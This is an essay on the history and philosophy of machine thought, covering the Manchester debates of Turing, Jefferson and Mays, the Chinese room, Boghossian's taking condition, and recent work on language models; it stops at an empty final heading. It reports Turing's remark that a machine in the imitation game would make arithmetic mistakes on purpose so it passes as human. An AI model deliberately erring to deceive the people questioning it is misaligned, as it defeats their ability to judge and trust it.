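# Does a Machine That Gives Correct Answers Think? Epistemic and Operational Definitions of Thought

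## How the question arose in Manchester, 1949 to 1952

Much of the modern discussion of whether a machine can think goes back to a dispute at the University of Manchester around 1950. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question with whether a machine could answer typed questions so well that an interrogator would often mistake it for a person. Wolfe Mays, who taught philosophy at the same university, replied in *Can Machines Think?* in 1952. He held that a machine's correct answers do not show that it thinks, because thinking, in the ordinary sense of the word, goes on in a conscious mind, and a machine can reach the answer without any such process. The two men disagreed mainly about what "thinking" means, and less about what engineers would one day be able to build.

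### The machines, and why newspapers called them brains

A computer in 1950 was physically a large set of electrical switches. Some machines used relays, in which an electromagnet pulls a metal contact open or shut. The faster ones used valves (called vacuum tubes in America), in which a small voltage turns a current on or off without moving parts. In both, one signal controls whether another gets through. An engineer can wire many such switches together to make a circuit that adds, compares or copies numbers.

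Manchester's first machine, which began running in June 1948, introduced the stored program: its memory held instructions as well as data. Turing compared this arrangement to a "human computer", which then meant a person who did calculations by fixed rules. That person has paper and a book of rules, and can carry out single steps. The machine has a store in place of the paper and rule book, an executive unit that carries out the steps, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. Each instruction is itself a number. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302", and the final 17 specifies the operation. Other instructions make the next step depend on whether a position holds a zero, so the machine can repeat a set of steps until a condition holds. An operator can give the machine a new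 job by loading new instructions, without changing the wiring. In 1950 the Manchester machine's store held about 165,000 binary digits, or some twenty kilobytes.

Newspapers had been calling such equipment "electronic brains" since at least 1946. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computing pioneer, protested in *The Times* on 7 November of that year. According to Gonçalves's *Can machines think?*, he feared laymen would suppose the equipment could "think for itself", when the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. The nickname had some basis, since nerves and computers both work by electricity, and people made much of that. Turing thought the importance given to electricity was a superstition, because Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer of the same general kind, would have run on wheels and cards. But he also encouraged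 the comparison with people. On the day of Hartree's protest, *The Daily Telegraph* carried Turing's forecast that, possibly in thirty years, asking a machine a question would be as easy as asking a man.

### Jefferson's sonnet

The best-known objection came from Geoffrey Jefferson (1886–1961), a surgeon whom Manchester had appointed to a personal chair in 1939. According to the Geoffrey Jefferson Brain Research Centre's *Who was Sir Geoffrey Jefferson?* (2022), this made him the first professor of neurosurgery in the United Kingdom. On 9 June 1949 he gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in London. He granted that a mechanical tortoise that shrank from bright light and loud noise might fool an onlooker into thinking it was alive, but said another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

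He set a much higher standard for minds. He would not agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine could produce poetry or music, such as a sonnet, "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and not because symbols happened to fall into a good order. The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure when it succeeded or grief when its valves fused, though he called signalling such feelings "an easy contrivance". A good sonnet would not have been enough to satisfy him, because his standard concerned what produced the sonnet, which no reader could check from the poem.

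*The Times* reported the passage the next day under the headline "No mind for mechanical man", and its reporter asked the Manchester computing laboratory for a reply. Turing replied that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field that the human intellect covers, "and eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because a machine's sonnet "will be better appreciated by another machine". The *British Medical Journal*, which published the oration two weeks later, doubted in an editorial that Turing was serious.

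### The seminar of 27 October 1949

That autumn Dorothy Emmet, Manchester's Professor of Philosophy, called a seminar to address Turing's claims, according to Jonathan Swinton's *Manchester minds and MIT ones*. Turing and Jefferson attended, along with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurophysiologist J. Z. Young, and Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to a chair of social studies. The minutes survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, credited to Turing and others. They are a rough draft, with remarks cut short and several speakers unidentified.

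Polanyi had circulated a statement in advance, which Blum (2010) later published in *Michael Polanyi*. It drew on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of formal logic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Polanyi concluded that the mind has a power of reflection that no one can formalise and no machine can have. Newman replied that a machine could produce Gödel's unprovable statements by following a definite rule. He thought that whether a machine could do anything radically new was a matter for experiment.

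The physiologists then spent much of the evening on brain-wave traces and on octopuses that forgot a simple trick within minutes once Young had cut out a certain centre of cells. Turing remarked that a machine that reaches a contradiction can go back and look for what led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this. Turing said that mathematicians do, and some of those present murmured about whether mathematicians are human beings.

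Emmet said that "the vital difference seems to be that a machine is not conscious", a point Mays later built on. Turing answered with a remark about doing the same sum on a blackboard consciously and by habit. Polanyi then returned to his own theme, that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing objected that nobody had specified the mind yet, which did not mean that nobody could.

Mays, then a young lecturer, attended the meeting. The minutes attribute no remarks to him, but he later passed copies to two Turing scholars, Jack Copeland and Andrew Hodges. In *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine*, Hodges counts the meeting among the things that stimulated Turing's article of the following year.

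The argument resumed at least once more before Christmas. Swinton found a card from J. Yule Bogue, who ran the drugs division of the chemical firm ICI, describing "an amusing evening discussion" with Turing, Jefferson, Polanyi and others, and suggesting that a digital computer might have helped to sort the arguments out. Gonçalves places the liveliest exchanges between Turing and Jefferson on this later occasion, arguing partly that the October minutes record none. The minutes do record one, about mathematicians, but it is short. Jefferson's recollection is better evidence for the later date. He remembered Turing cycling home past midnight, in winter rain, from a dinner that followed a meeting in the Philosophy Department.

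### Turing's article and the imitation game

Turing's article appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. Robin Gandy, his friend and only doctoral student, recalled him reading parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and thought he intended it "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". Gonçalves reads it as essentially a reply to Hartree, Polanyi and Jefferson. Chess had been Turing's usual test of machine intelligence. In Gonçalves's account, Turing dropped it because Polanyi was unimpressed by a game that machines can play because people can state its rules, and chose conversation because Jefferson had asked for sonnets. The part about Polanyi is partly conjecture, since his remark about chess comes from a 1958 book and does not appear in the minutes. The link with Jefferson is firmer, because Turing owned an offprint of Jefferson's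 oration and marked two passages in it, one about the sonnet and one about René Descartes, who in 1637 had proposed telling men from machines by talking to them.

Turing begins the article with the question "Can machines think?" He declines to answer it by studying how people use the words, which he thought would end in something like a Gallup poll. Instead, he describes a game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and an interrogator (C) in another. C knows the two only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking questions. The answers are typed so that voices give nothing away. A tries to make C decide wrongly, while B tries to help C, probably best by telling the truth. Then a machine takes A's place, and Turing replaces his original question with the question of whether C will go wrong as often as before.

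He restated it several times. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of players, including a machine that imitates a man and a machine that imitates another machine, and argues that Turing meant it as a thought experiment, not a laboratory protocol. Turing did leave a good deal open, such as how many interrogators one would need. He also said explicitly that he was asking whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well, not whether the computers of 1950 would.

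The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate, and after a pause of about thirty seconds gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621. The right answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. A machine therefore does well in the game by giving the answers a person would be likely to give, which are not always correct.

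Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a store of about a thousand million binary digits would play the imitation game well enough to fool an average interrogator at least three times in ten after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

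In the article, Turing names Jefferson as the spokesman for what he calls the argument from consciousness. Blum finds it interesting that Turing credited the objection to a neurologist, when a philosopher had put it to him at the seminar. Turing quotes Jefferson's demand for a sonnet and imagines an oral examination. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. Turing doubts that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if its answers kept up that standard. He adds that on the most extreme form of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to *be* the machine, and that the same would be true of other people.

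### Mays's reply

Wolfe Mays (1912–2005) took his doctorate at Cambridge, where he attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's lectures, and came to Manchester in 1946. According to the Whitehead Research Project's *Wolfe Mays (1912–2005)*, he had been working on how far a machine could simulate mental activity, and he discussed the question with Turing and Polanyi. In the early 1950s he and Dietrich Prinz, of the electrical firm Ferranti, built one of the first relay machines for logic in Britain.

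Mays's reply to Turing briefly describes how a logical machine works. The operator feeds in the premises, and the machine runs through every combination of true and false, strikes out those that conflict with the premises, and displays the rest. Given "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains", it starts with four combinations and ends with one, in which the match is off. Mays comments that "insight does not come in at all".

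In his later career he worked mostly with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it. He did much to launch the British Society for Phenomenology and edited its journal from 1970 until his death. The obituary in Radical Philosophy, *Wolfe Mays, 1912–2005*, describes his style of discussion as "as incisive as it was sometimes vitriolic".

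The reply appeared in the journal *Philosophy* in April 1952, but Mays seems to have begun it well before that. He wrote in his opening sentence that *The Times* had quoted Turing "about a year ago" on how far a machine could think for itself. The newspaper printed that remark in June 1949, so the sentence fits the end of 1950, soon after Turing's article came out, much better than 1952. In 2000 Mays published an account of the seminar, with a paraphrase of the minutes, and in *My Reply to Turing* (2001) he marked the fiftieth anniversary of his own article.

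Mays argued that Turing had changed the meaning of the word "thinking". He wrote that thinking is "usually defined epistemically", by which he meant psychologically, whereas Turing's usage would count any bank of relays or valves that gives the correct answer as thinking. As a counterexample, he described a man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into the racing page of a newspaper. It does not follow from the man's correct pick that he exercised any judgment.

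An epistemic definition, in Mays's sense, treats thinking as consciously judging and knowing that something is true. An operational definition applies a term to whatever passes a given test, and Mays took Turing to be offering one. A process definition treats thinking as the right kind of internal processing, conscious or not. The American philosopher Ned Block defended this third kind in 1981 under the name "psychologism". His paper is known for a thought experiment that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes, people often call a knockdown objection to Turing's test. Someone who accepts a process definition can agree with Mays that it matters how an answer is produced, but deny that it has to be produced consciously.

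## Thinking defined as conscious judgment

Mays never wrote out his epistemic definition in full. He came closest when he compared a man and a machine that draw the same conclusion. He thought the two look much the same from outside, because in both cases propositions go in and an answer comes out after a short pause. But the man has thought about the propositions and knows whether they are true, a process Mays called "something entirely different from the logical formulae contemplated". Elsewhere he spoke of "conscious judgment". Together these remarks give roughly this definition: a person thinks that something is so when they consciously consider what a proposition means and judge it to be true.

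This section uses "judging" where Mays wrote of "knowing", because nobody can know something false. On his wording, a man who carefully adds up a bill and gets the wrong total has not been thinking, and Mays cannot have meant that.

### Awareness, understanding and feeling

Even with the repair, Mays wanted a thinker to be aware, to understand what the symbols mean, and to have feelings and a will, and he treated these requirements as interchangeable.

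He stated the point about awareness as a "confession of faith". He accepted, on the evidence of introspection, that there are "private psychological events". He wrote that we can each inspect our own mind directly, but not our neighbour's. In his view, a machine has no such private life and "does not indulge in reverie when at its task". Later in the article, when he discusses logic, he uses understanding to mean knowing what the symbols stand for and whether what they express is true. He also held that people "think and will because they sense and feel", and joked that Kant's *Critique* is one of the few places to find pure thought. He cited the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who liked to compare minds with calculating machines but thought it wrong to separate thought completely from feeling.

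Awareness, understanding, judgment and feeling do not always occur together. A man lost in a daydream is aware but may not be judging anything. A clerk who looks up a train understands the timetable and judges that the train leaves at 9.15, and it is hard to see what feeling adds. Feeling is the weakest part of the definition. Mays read Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from emotion as a claim about what causes creative minds to produce poetry. That claim may be true of poets, but something that causes thinking in human beings is not necessarily part of what "thinking" means.

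Whether anyone can understand without being aware is a harder question, and evidence that human judgment is often unconscious is relevant to it. Some philosophers now treat understanding separately from awareness. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models (neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions) have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for internal representations and dispositions to act, neither of which is the same as awareness.

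### What Mays took from Johnson

Mays cites the first chapter of Part II of *Logic*, by the Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson, on the difference between thinking about propositions and the logic of them. In a review of the book, Broad (1922) picked out Johnson's distinction between two conditions of a valid inference. The "constitutive" condition is that the premises are true and imply the conclusion. The "epistemic" condition is that a thinker can know the premises, and know that they imply the conclusion, without first knowing the conclusion.

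Suppose a ship's purser reasons that everyone aboard is vaccinated and that Jones is aboard, so Jones is vaccinated. If the purser learned the general fact by checking every passenger's papers, including Jones's, the premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the argument can't teach him anything about Jones. If he instead relied on the word of the port doctor, who turned away anyone without papers, the argument can tell him something new. John Stuart Mill had complained that syllogisms assume what they set out to prove, and Johnson restated the complaint using this distinction between an argument that is sound and one that can also teach the reasoner something. According to Broad, thinkers meet the epistemic condition in a great many cases, such as when they accept the general premise on authority or find it self-evident.

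The distinction between implication and inference supports part of Mays's view. One proposition can imply another whether or not anyone thinks about them, but inferring is something a thinker does. The logician Susan Stebbing defined inference as a mental process in which a thinker passes from some propositions to another. A logic machine can show that a conclusion follows without anybody coming to know it.

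But Johnson's condition, as Broad states it, concerns what a thinker can know and in what order, not consciousness or feeling. Mays added those when he explained "epistemically" as "i.e. psychologically". Someone could accept all of Johnson's distinction and still hold that an unconscious process meets the epistemic condition. Stebbing noticed that a judgment may seem immediate and later turn out to have involved drawing a conclusion, so a person can apparently infer without noticing it. Mays needed further arguments to get from Johnson's condition to conscious judgment, and he offered four.

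### The argument from the dictionary

Turing had refused to go by how people use words, but Mays thought usage mattered. He cited the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defined a machine as a set of parts that move mechanically, unlike "a being having life, consciousness and will". He argued that words mean what people now use them to mean, and that people use "machine" for things without consciousness and "thinking" for something only conscious beings do. On these premises, "machines can think" comes close to a contradiction, and Mays called the puzzle one "of our own making".

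This conclusion is only about the meanings of two words. Mays suggested replacing "machine" with a neutral word such as "artifice", but we can then ask whether the artifice thinks, and we can't answer that from a dictionary. He also admitted that if we met a device that behaved intelligently and looked nothing like a man, we might not be able to decide whether it was a mechanism or a man from Mars. We would have no such doubt if the definition had already answered the question.

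Usage has also changed since 1952. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many people feel compelled to describe language models as if they had inner lives like ours. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. It also describes an argument from ordinary usage, by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that counts against Mays. They argue that we routinely say, and mean literally, that a language model answered a question. Answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies us in saying that the model answered also justifies us in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it.

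A philosopher might reply that usage deserves little weight in either direction, and cite the survey as a good reason. Millière and Buckner report that most specialists think current language models are unlikely to be conscious. If 67% of the public can be wrong about that, the public of 1952 could have been wrong in refusing to say that any machine thinks.

### The argument that a calculus saves thought

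Mays found another argument in an 1892 article by Johnson, who wrote that a symbolic calculus is "an instrument for economizing the exertion of intelligence", just as a material machine saves muscular effort. In algebra, for example, you put a problem into symbols, rearrange them by rule, and turn the last line back into words. While rearranging the symbols, you hardly need to think about what they stand for. Mays concluded that a logical calculus is in a sense "the very antithesis of thinking". By this argument, a machine that only runs a calculus is following a procedure that people use in place of thinking.

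The fact that a calculus saves its user some thought does not show that no thinking occurs in the process. A barrister who gives a file to a junior saves himself a good deal of thought, but the junior still has to think. Mays needs the further premise that following rules without attending to their meaning never counts as thought.

Johnson's book contains material for a better version of Mays's argument. Broad explains that people can often apply the basic rules of deduction blindly and safely, but they first learn these rules by examining particular inferences and seeing that what makes one valid would make any other of the same form valid. Johnson called this "intuitive induction", and Broad says it requires insight into the particular subject matter. Mays could therefore have said that a machine applies rules but cannot discover them, which was a fair description of the relay machines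 of his day.

The argument that machines lack insight because they only run calculi is less fair now than it was. *Language and Thought* (2025) contrasts programs built for deduction, whose inferences may be excellent but cover a limited range, with neural networks, which have done far better at non-deductive inference. This does not prove that the networks have insight, but it does remove the premise that a machine can only manipulate symbols by rules someone has laid down for it.

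### Thinking by proxy

The argument that has lasted best concerns the people around the machine. It runs as follows:

1. Marks that a machine rearranges by rule are "a meaningless array of marks" until someone translates them back into the things they stand for.
2. It takes intelligence to put a problem into marks, to write the rules, and to read the result as an answer.
3. People do all of this.
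4. So the thinking belongs to the people, and the machine has it "only by proxy".

In support, Mays quoted Hartree, who still maintained in his 1950 book that the designer and operator must do all the thinking beforehand. Mays also described how a machine comes to "mimic" a human computer. A programmer asks the human how he does the sum, codes the answer as a string of 1s and 0s, and puts it into the machine. Mays thought one might as well say that a pianola, which plays a piano from a perforated roll, mimics a pianist. Another machine could perhaps do the programming, but someone must have programmed that one, and sooner or later we arrive at a human being.

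An obvious reply to Hartree is that where a method comes from does not settle whether someone using it is thinking. A schoolgirl dividing 4,371 by 31 is thinking, even though she learned long division from her teacher. Hartree also blurs the difference between knowing how to find an answer and knowing the answer. The designers built the machine to get answers that they knew how to find but did not yet have.

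The premise about who writes the rules is even weaker when a machine learns its program. Nobody writes instructions telling a language model how to answer a question. Over millions or billions of training examples, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce the error. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on short symbolic programs, where it had to find a value by following a chain of assignments from one variable to another. The network started with shallow shortcuts but ended with a general method that worked for any variables and values. The researchers had to intervene on its inner workings to find out what that method was. They had chosen the task and the examples, but they had not done that thinking beforehand.

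Mays had partly anticipated this. Turing had suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and Mays answered that such a machine would start out with ideas "inserted not by a benevolent Deity, but by a human programmer". Today one might say that the people who wrote the training text inserted them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have developed a similar view, which they call bibliotechnism. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, language models are cultural technologies whose output has meaning only because it derives from text that people wrote. This is the proxy argument with authors in place of programmers. Lederman and Mahowald also point out that language models seem able to introduce new names, for example for the parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. This is a difficulty for the view because such names have no earlier human use from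 which to inherit a meaning. They suggest that if intentions are part of the best explanation of this behaviour, then the model has them.

Learning therefore refutes much of the premise about authorship, but the premise about meaning is still in dispute. According to one influential theory, a name refers to a thing because a chain of uses leads back to when someone first named it. Some philosophers think a language model can belong to such a chain. Others reply that to belong to the chain, a speaker has to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did.

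### The Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People push Chinese characters under the door, he looks up what to do with them, and he pushes other characters back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, and that running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

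Searle's argument does not depend on who wrote the rule book. The book could contain the weights of a trained network, and Searle could in principle do the multiplications by hand. The argument therefore applies to learned programs, unlike Hartree's remark.

The usual answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system of man, book and paper may understand Chinese, just as a person understands English although no single nerve cell does. Searle replied that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. There would then be no system apart from him, and he still would not understand Chinese. His critics said that a man might carry out in his head a process that understands things he does not. From here the two sides mostly restate their positions. Searle can report what he is aware of, but they disagree about whether his awareness is any guide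 to what the system understands.

Searle's argument was originally about understanding, and only later did he make it about consciousness, so he too came to link the two, which Mays had conflated. He differed from Mays about machines, since he thought the brain was a machine and that another machine with the same causal powers could think.

### The argument from pitch and vibration

Mays's remaining argument is against any attempt to define thinking by behaviour. If "thinks" meant behaving in a certain way, it would be contradictory to say that a person was thinking but not behaving in that way. Mays held that we can always affirm one and deny the other without contradiction. For example, a patient may truthfully say that he feels a pain in his left molar while the dentist finds nothing wrong with the tooth. So statements about minds do not translate into statements about behaviour, and behaviour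 can at most make statements about minds probable.

The tooth is a poor example because decay is not behaviour. A behaviourist would translate the pain into wincing, complaining and holding one's jaw. Mays took a better example from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Physicists identify middle C with a vibration of 256 cycles a second, but they could not have discovered the connection unless people could already recognise middle C by ear and count vibrations without listening for a note. "Middle C" and "256 cycles a second" therefore had different meanings before the discovery. In the same way, Mays argued, we must know what it is like to see green or to be angry before we can find out which behaviour goes with it.

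Mays seems right that "middle C" and "256 vibrations a second" differ in meaning. But the example supports his case less than he thought, because physicists went on to conclude that both name the same thing. Someone might similarly find that judging is a certain kind of process in a brain or a machine. Mays answered that the correlations for mental states were much looser than those for pitch, "and in many points of detail quite undetermined". That described the psychology of his time, but it gave no reason why the correlations must stay loose.

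Mays's conclusion also concedes something to Turing, because if behaviour makes it probable that a person is thinking, then behaviour is evidence of thinking. Mays relied on this when he rejected Turing's charge of solipsism, saying that we can have indirect knowledge of other people's minds. He would have to explain why the same behaviour is not evidence of thinking in a machine, and appealing to the dictionary definition is not enough.

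### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

These arguments leave open what a thinker has to do besides reach the right conclusion. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gave an exact answer for one kind of thinking, drawing conclusions. In his example, he wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Logicians call this form of argument, from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", modus ponens.

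Boghossian, following the logician Gottlob Frege, thought that inference depends on how the thinker views the relation between the thoughts. His requirement, which he called the taking condition, is that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion for that reason. It isn't enough for one thought to follow others, or even for the earlier thoughts to cause the later one. If a habitually depressed man thinks "I am having so much fun", and this regularly and directly makes him think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", he has not inferred the suffering from the fun.

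The condition explains two otherwise puzzling cases. A mathematician ought to worry if you show her that her premises only make her conclusion likely, but a scientist need not, even if they wrote the same steps, because they took those steps to give different kinds of support. Similarly, if someone says he inferred Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms of arithmetic with no steps in between, we feel that he can't have. The theorem does follow from the axioms, but no ordinary person could see them as supporting it without a proof.

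This makes Mays's idea of understanding much more precise, and it allows for error, since people can mistake bad reasons for good ones. Boghossian limits his subject from the start to conscious, voluntary reasoning. Such reasoning may be quick and take little effort, as in the rain example, but he sets aside automatic, unconscious processes. Later he gives a reason to think that conscious reasoning matters. If a conclusion simply comes to you, full rationality requires you to ask whether to accept it, and to do that you have to make the reasoning explicit. This argument is about full rationality, and someone may think without being fully rational.

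### Carroll's tortoise

It is hard to say what "taking" is. Treating it as a further belief, which is the natural suggestion, can lead to an infinite regress, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. In his dialogue, a tortoise grants Achilles the premises of a simple argument but declines to accept the conclusion. In the rain example, the tortoise would grant that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, but not see why he must agree that the streets are wet. Achilles asks him to grant also that if both premises are true, then the streets are wet. The tortoise grants this and asks why he must accept the conclusion now that there are three premises. Achilles then needs a fourth premise, which says that if those three are true the streets are wet, and so on without end. At some point a thinker has to go from premises to conclusion without adding another premise.

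Boghossian therefore considered treating the belief as background. But he could not explain how a background belief differs from a premise without saying what it is to base a conclusion on something, which was his original question. He also considered an intuition, in which it just seems that the conclusion follows. This avoids some of the trouble, because a seeming needs no justification, but he could not see how it would explain why the thinker is justified in concluding that the streets are wet.

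Boghossian was attracted to the idea that the thinker follows a rule, modus ponens, without having a belief about it, but he ran into the regress again. To follow a rule such as "answer every email at once", I must grasp what it says, notice that an email has come, and conclude that I should answer it. So following a rule takes an inference, and if every inference means following a rule, I can never begin. Suppose instead that I am merely disposed to go from such premises to such conclusions. That again describes only one thought causing another, as in the case of the depressed man. Boghossian ended by accepting that rule-following can't be analysed further. He added that reasoning might then be as hard as consciousness to fit into a scientific picture of the world.

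Several philosophers found this unacceptable. Wright (2012) agreed that nothing automatic and unconscious could satisfy the taking condition, and recommended dropping it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, replaces the condition with a different test. He asks any theory of inference to explain why there is something badly wrong with saying "It rained, so the streets are wet, but that doesn't follow", much as there is with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Others keep a weaker version of the condition. *Inference and the taking condition* treats taking as an aspect of believing the premises rather than a separate belief. Boghossian (2018),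 in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, answered his critics and kept his view that inference is something a thinker does.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's account of inference comes closer to something a machine might have. They count a transition between thoughts as an inference if the thoughts have a sentence-like structure, a rule built into the mind carries the thinker from one structure to the other, and nothing else intervenes. The thinker need not be aware of the rule. This also answers the tortoise's objection, because a built-in rule is not a premise. Cameron Buckner does not require sentence-like structure either. He describes lions in a South African reserve that do not normally hunt giraffes, since a giraffe can kill with a kick, but have learned to attack when one is stuck in a sandy riverbed. In his view, a lioness who recognizes that the situation is one of the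 safe ones has made an inference.

### Whether a machine can take anything to support anything

Boghossian quotes a 2007 passage in which Philip Pettit denied that robots could reason. The kind of robot Pettit had in mind may form true beliefs, but it cannot ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what it believes. A current language model will readily discuss whether two propositions are consistent. The remaining question from Pettit's argument is whether anything in the model corresponds to caring about the result.

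Millière and Buckner apply the taking condition to language models. The condition concerns what a thinker does with beliefs, so if language models have no beliefs, they do not infer, however good their answers are. Millière and Buckner find the case for reasoning in language models "somewhat tenuous" on such demanding accounts. On accounts like that of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, they find increasingly suggestive evidence that networks of this type can meet the requirement, at least in principle.

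In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious, so they discard Mays's requirement of awareness. They argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate, which means going from one thought to another because the two are linked, as "Paris" brings up "France". They identify associations by what can break the link, and reasons cannot. If you were once sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, its smell may turn your stomach for years, even if you learn that someone had poisoned that particular plate. Encountering the fish many times without being sick can break the link, and so can pairing it with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that training changes a language model in just these two ways.

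A language model also often changes its answer when a user gives it reasons in conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that the model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. In their view, any beliefs the model has are in its weights, so what the user says cannot become a belief and therefore cannot be the reason for which the model answers. A critic could call this the weakest step in their argument, because they count passing judgments as thoughts alongside standing beliefs, and a judgment that lasts only as long as the conversation would not need a change in the weights. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that when a model picks up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, it does not look much like association.

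Some writers on machines prefer to avoid the philosophical question. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) recommends replacing "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample, because the word has no psychological overtones. Boghossian and Johnson, however, use "inference" as a psychological term. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that language models do not understand or know in the demanding sense, but still counts what they do as reasoning.

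Many recent models write out their steps before they answer, often using "since" and "therefore", but these words do not establish that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion. Boghossian rejected a similar idea about people, that someone infers if they would cite the premises when asked for their reasons. He argued that what a person says afterwards may be very good evidence of their reason but cannot make it their reason. Such statements are weaker evidence in language models than in people. Millière and Buckner report studies in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and in which some models did even better after training on nonsensical steps.

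## Human thinking that is not conscious

We can test the word "consciously" in Mays's definition on human beings, since nobody doubts that they think. If people often judge, calculate and solve problems without being conscious of doing it, then either they are often not thinking when they do these things, or thinking doesn't have to be conscious.

### Turing's two ways of adding

At the 1949 seminar, Turing answered Emmet's point about consciousness by saying that he could do an addition sum on the blackboard by "a conscious working towards the solution" or by "a routine, habitual method". If he makes no slips, he gets the same total either way. He can still add without being conscious of the working, which suggests that consciousness is not what makes the activity adding.

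The example is less clear in the minutes, where either Turing or the note-taker ran two points together. It begins with two ways of adding but ends with two levels of a single act, the method Turing consciously follows and the neural mechanism that operates "unconsciously all the while". In this version, even the most careful adder depends on a mechanism he knows nothing about. Turing went on to say that it would be impossible to find the program in quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

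Mays could have accepted the point about the nerves, and said that thinking is the conscious part and the nerves only make it possible. The point about habit is more awkward for him, but habit usually changes the steps a person takes as well as their awareness of them. A child who adds 7 and 8 may count on from 7, while an adult simply remembers 15. If we hesitate to call the adult's answer thinking, the reason may be that he skipped the steps, not that he was unaware of them. A bookkeeper who goes through the same steps twice, first paying attention and then thinking about something else, would be a cleaner case.

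Mays would probably have said that the bookkeeper isn't thinking about the sum the second time. The dictionary entry he relied on includes a sense of "machine" for a person who acts "merely from habit or obedience to a rule, without intelligence". He thought the people most like computers were the lightning calculators, who do huge sums in their heads and who, he said, were often uneducated. It is reasonable enough to say that people do sums without thinking, since they say "I did it without thinking" about routine work, but it is harder to say the same about judgments and discoveries.

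### Marbe's weights

Around 1900 Karl Marbe, a lecturer in philosophy at Würzburg, ran experiments to find out what is in people's minds when they make a judgment. Philosophers had given incompatible answers. Wilhelm Wundt held that judging means taking a whole idea apart, while Christoph Sigwart held that it means putting ideas together. In *Experimentell psychologische Untersuchungen über das Urteil*, Marbe (1901) blamed the disagreement on each scholar's reliance on what he noticed in himself.

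Marbe handed two professors, Külpe and Roetteken, a pair of weights that looked alike. Each man, in a separate session, lifted one weight and then the other with the same hand, turned the heavier one upside down, and at once described everything that had passed through his mind since the second lift. Each did this three times. In three more trials, each man sang or whistled the note of a tuning fork, and in another three he fixed his eyes on the brightest of three grey papers. Marbe counted all eighteen actions as judgments because each could be right or wrong.

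With weights of 25 and 110 grams, Külpe reported hearing the words "turn over" in his mind, feeling the usual pressure and movement, and noticing nothing else. With 70 and 105 grams, Roetteken felt doubt and pictured a question mark. Külpe reproduced two of the three notes "by reflex", with no other conscious event. Marbe counted another experience alongside the judgment in only six of the eighteen trials, and those six had nothing in common. He concluded that no accompanying experience turns a perception into a judgment.

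Marbe defined judgments from the start as conscious events that can be right or wrong, and he counted turning the weight as a judgment only so far as the man was aware of turning it. His trials therefore did not show that people judge unconsciously. He also had only two observers for them, both academics reporting from memory. But these were trained men who looked for whatever in consciousness makes a judgment a judgment, and they didn't find it. That is still a problem for Mays, who accepted other people's introspection as evidence as well as his own.

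### Stockings and detergents

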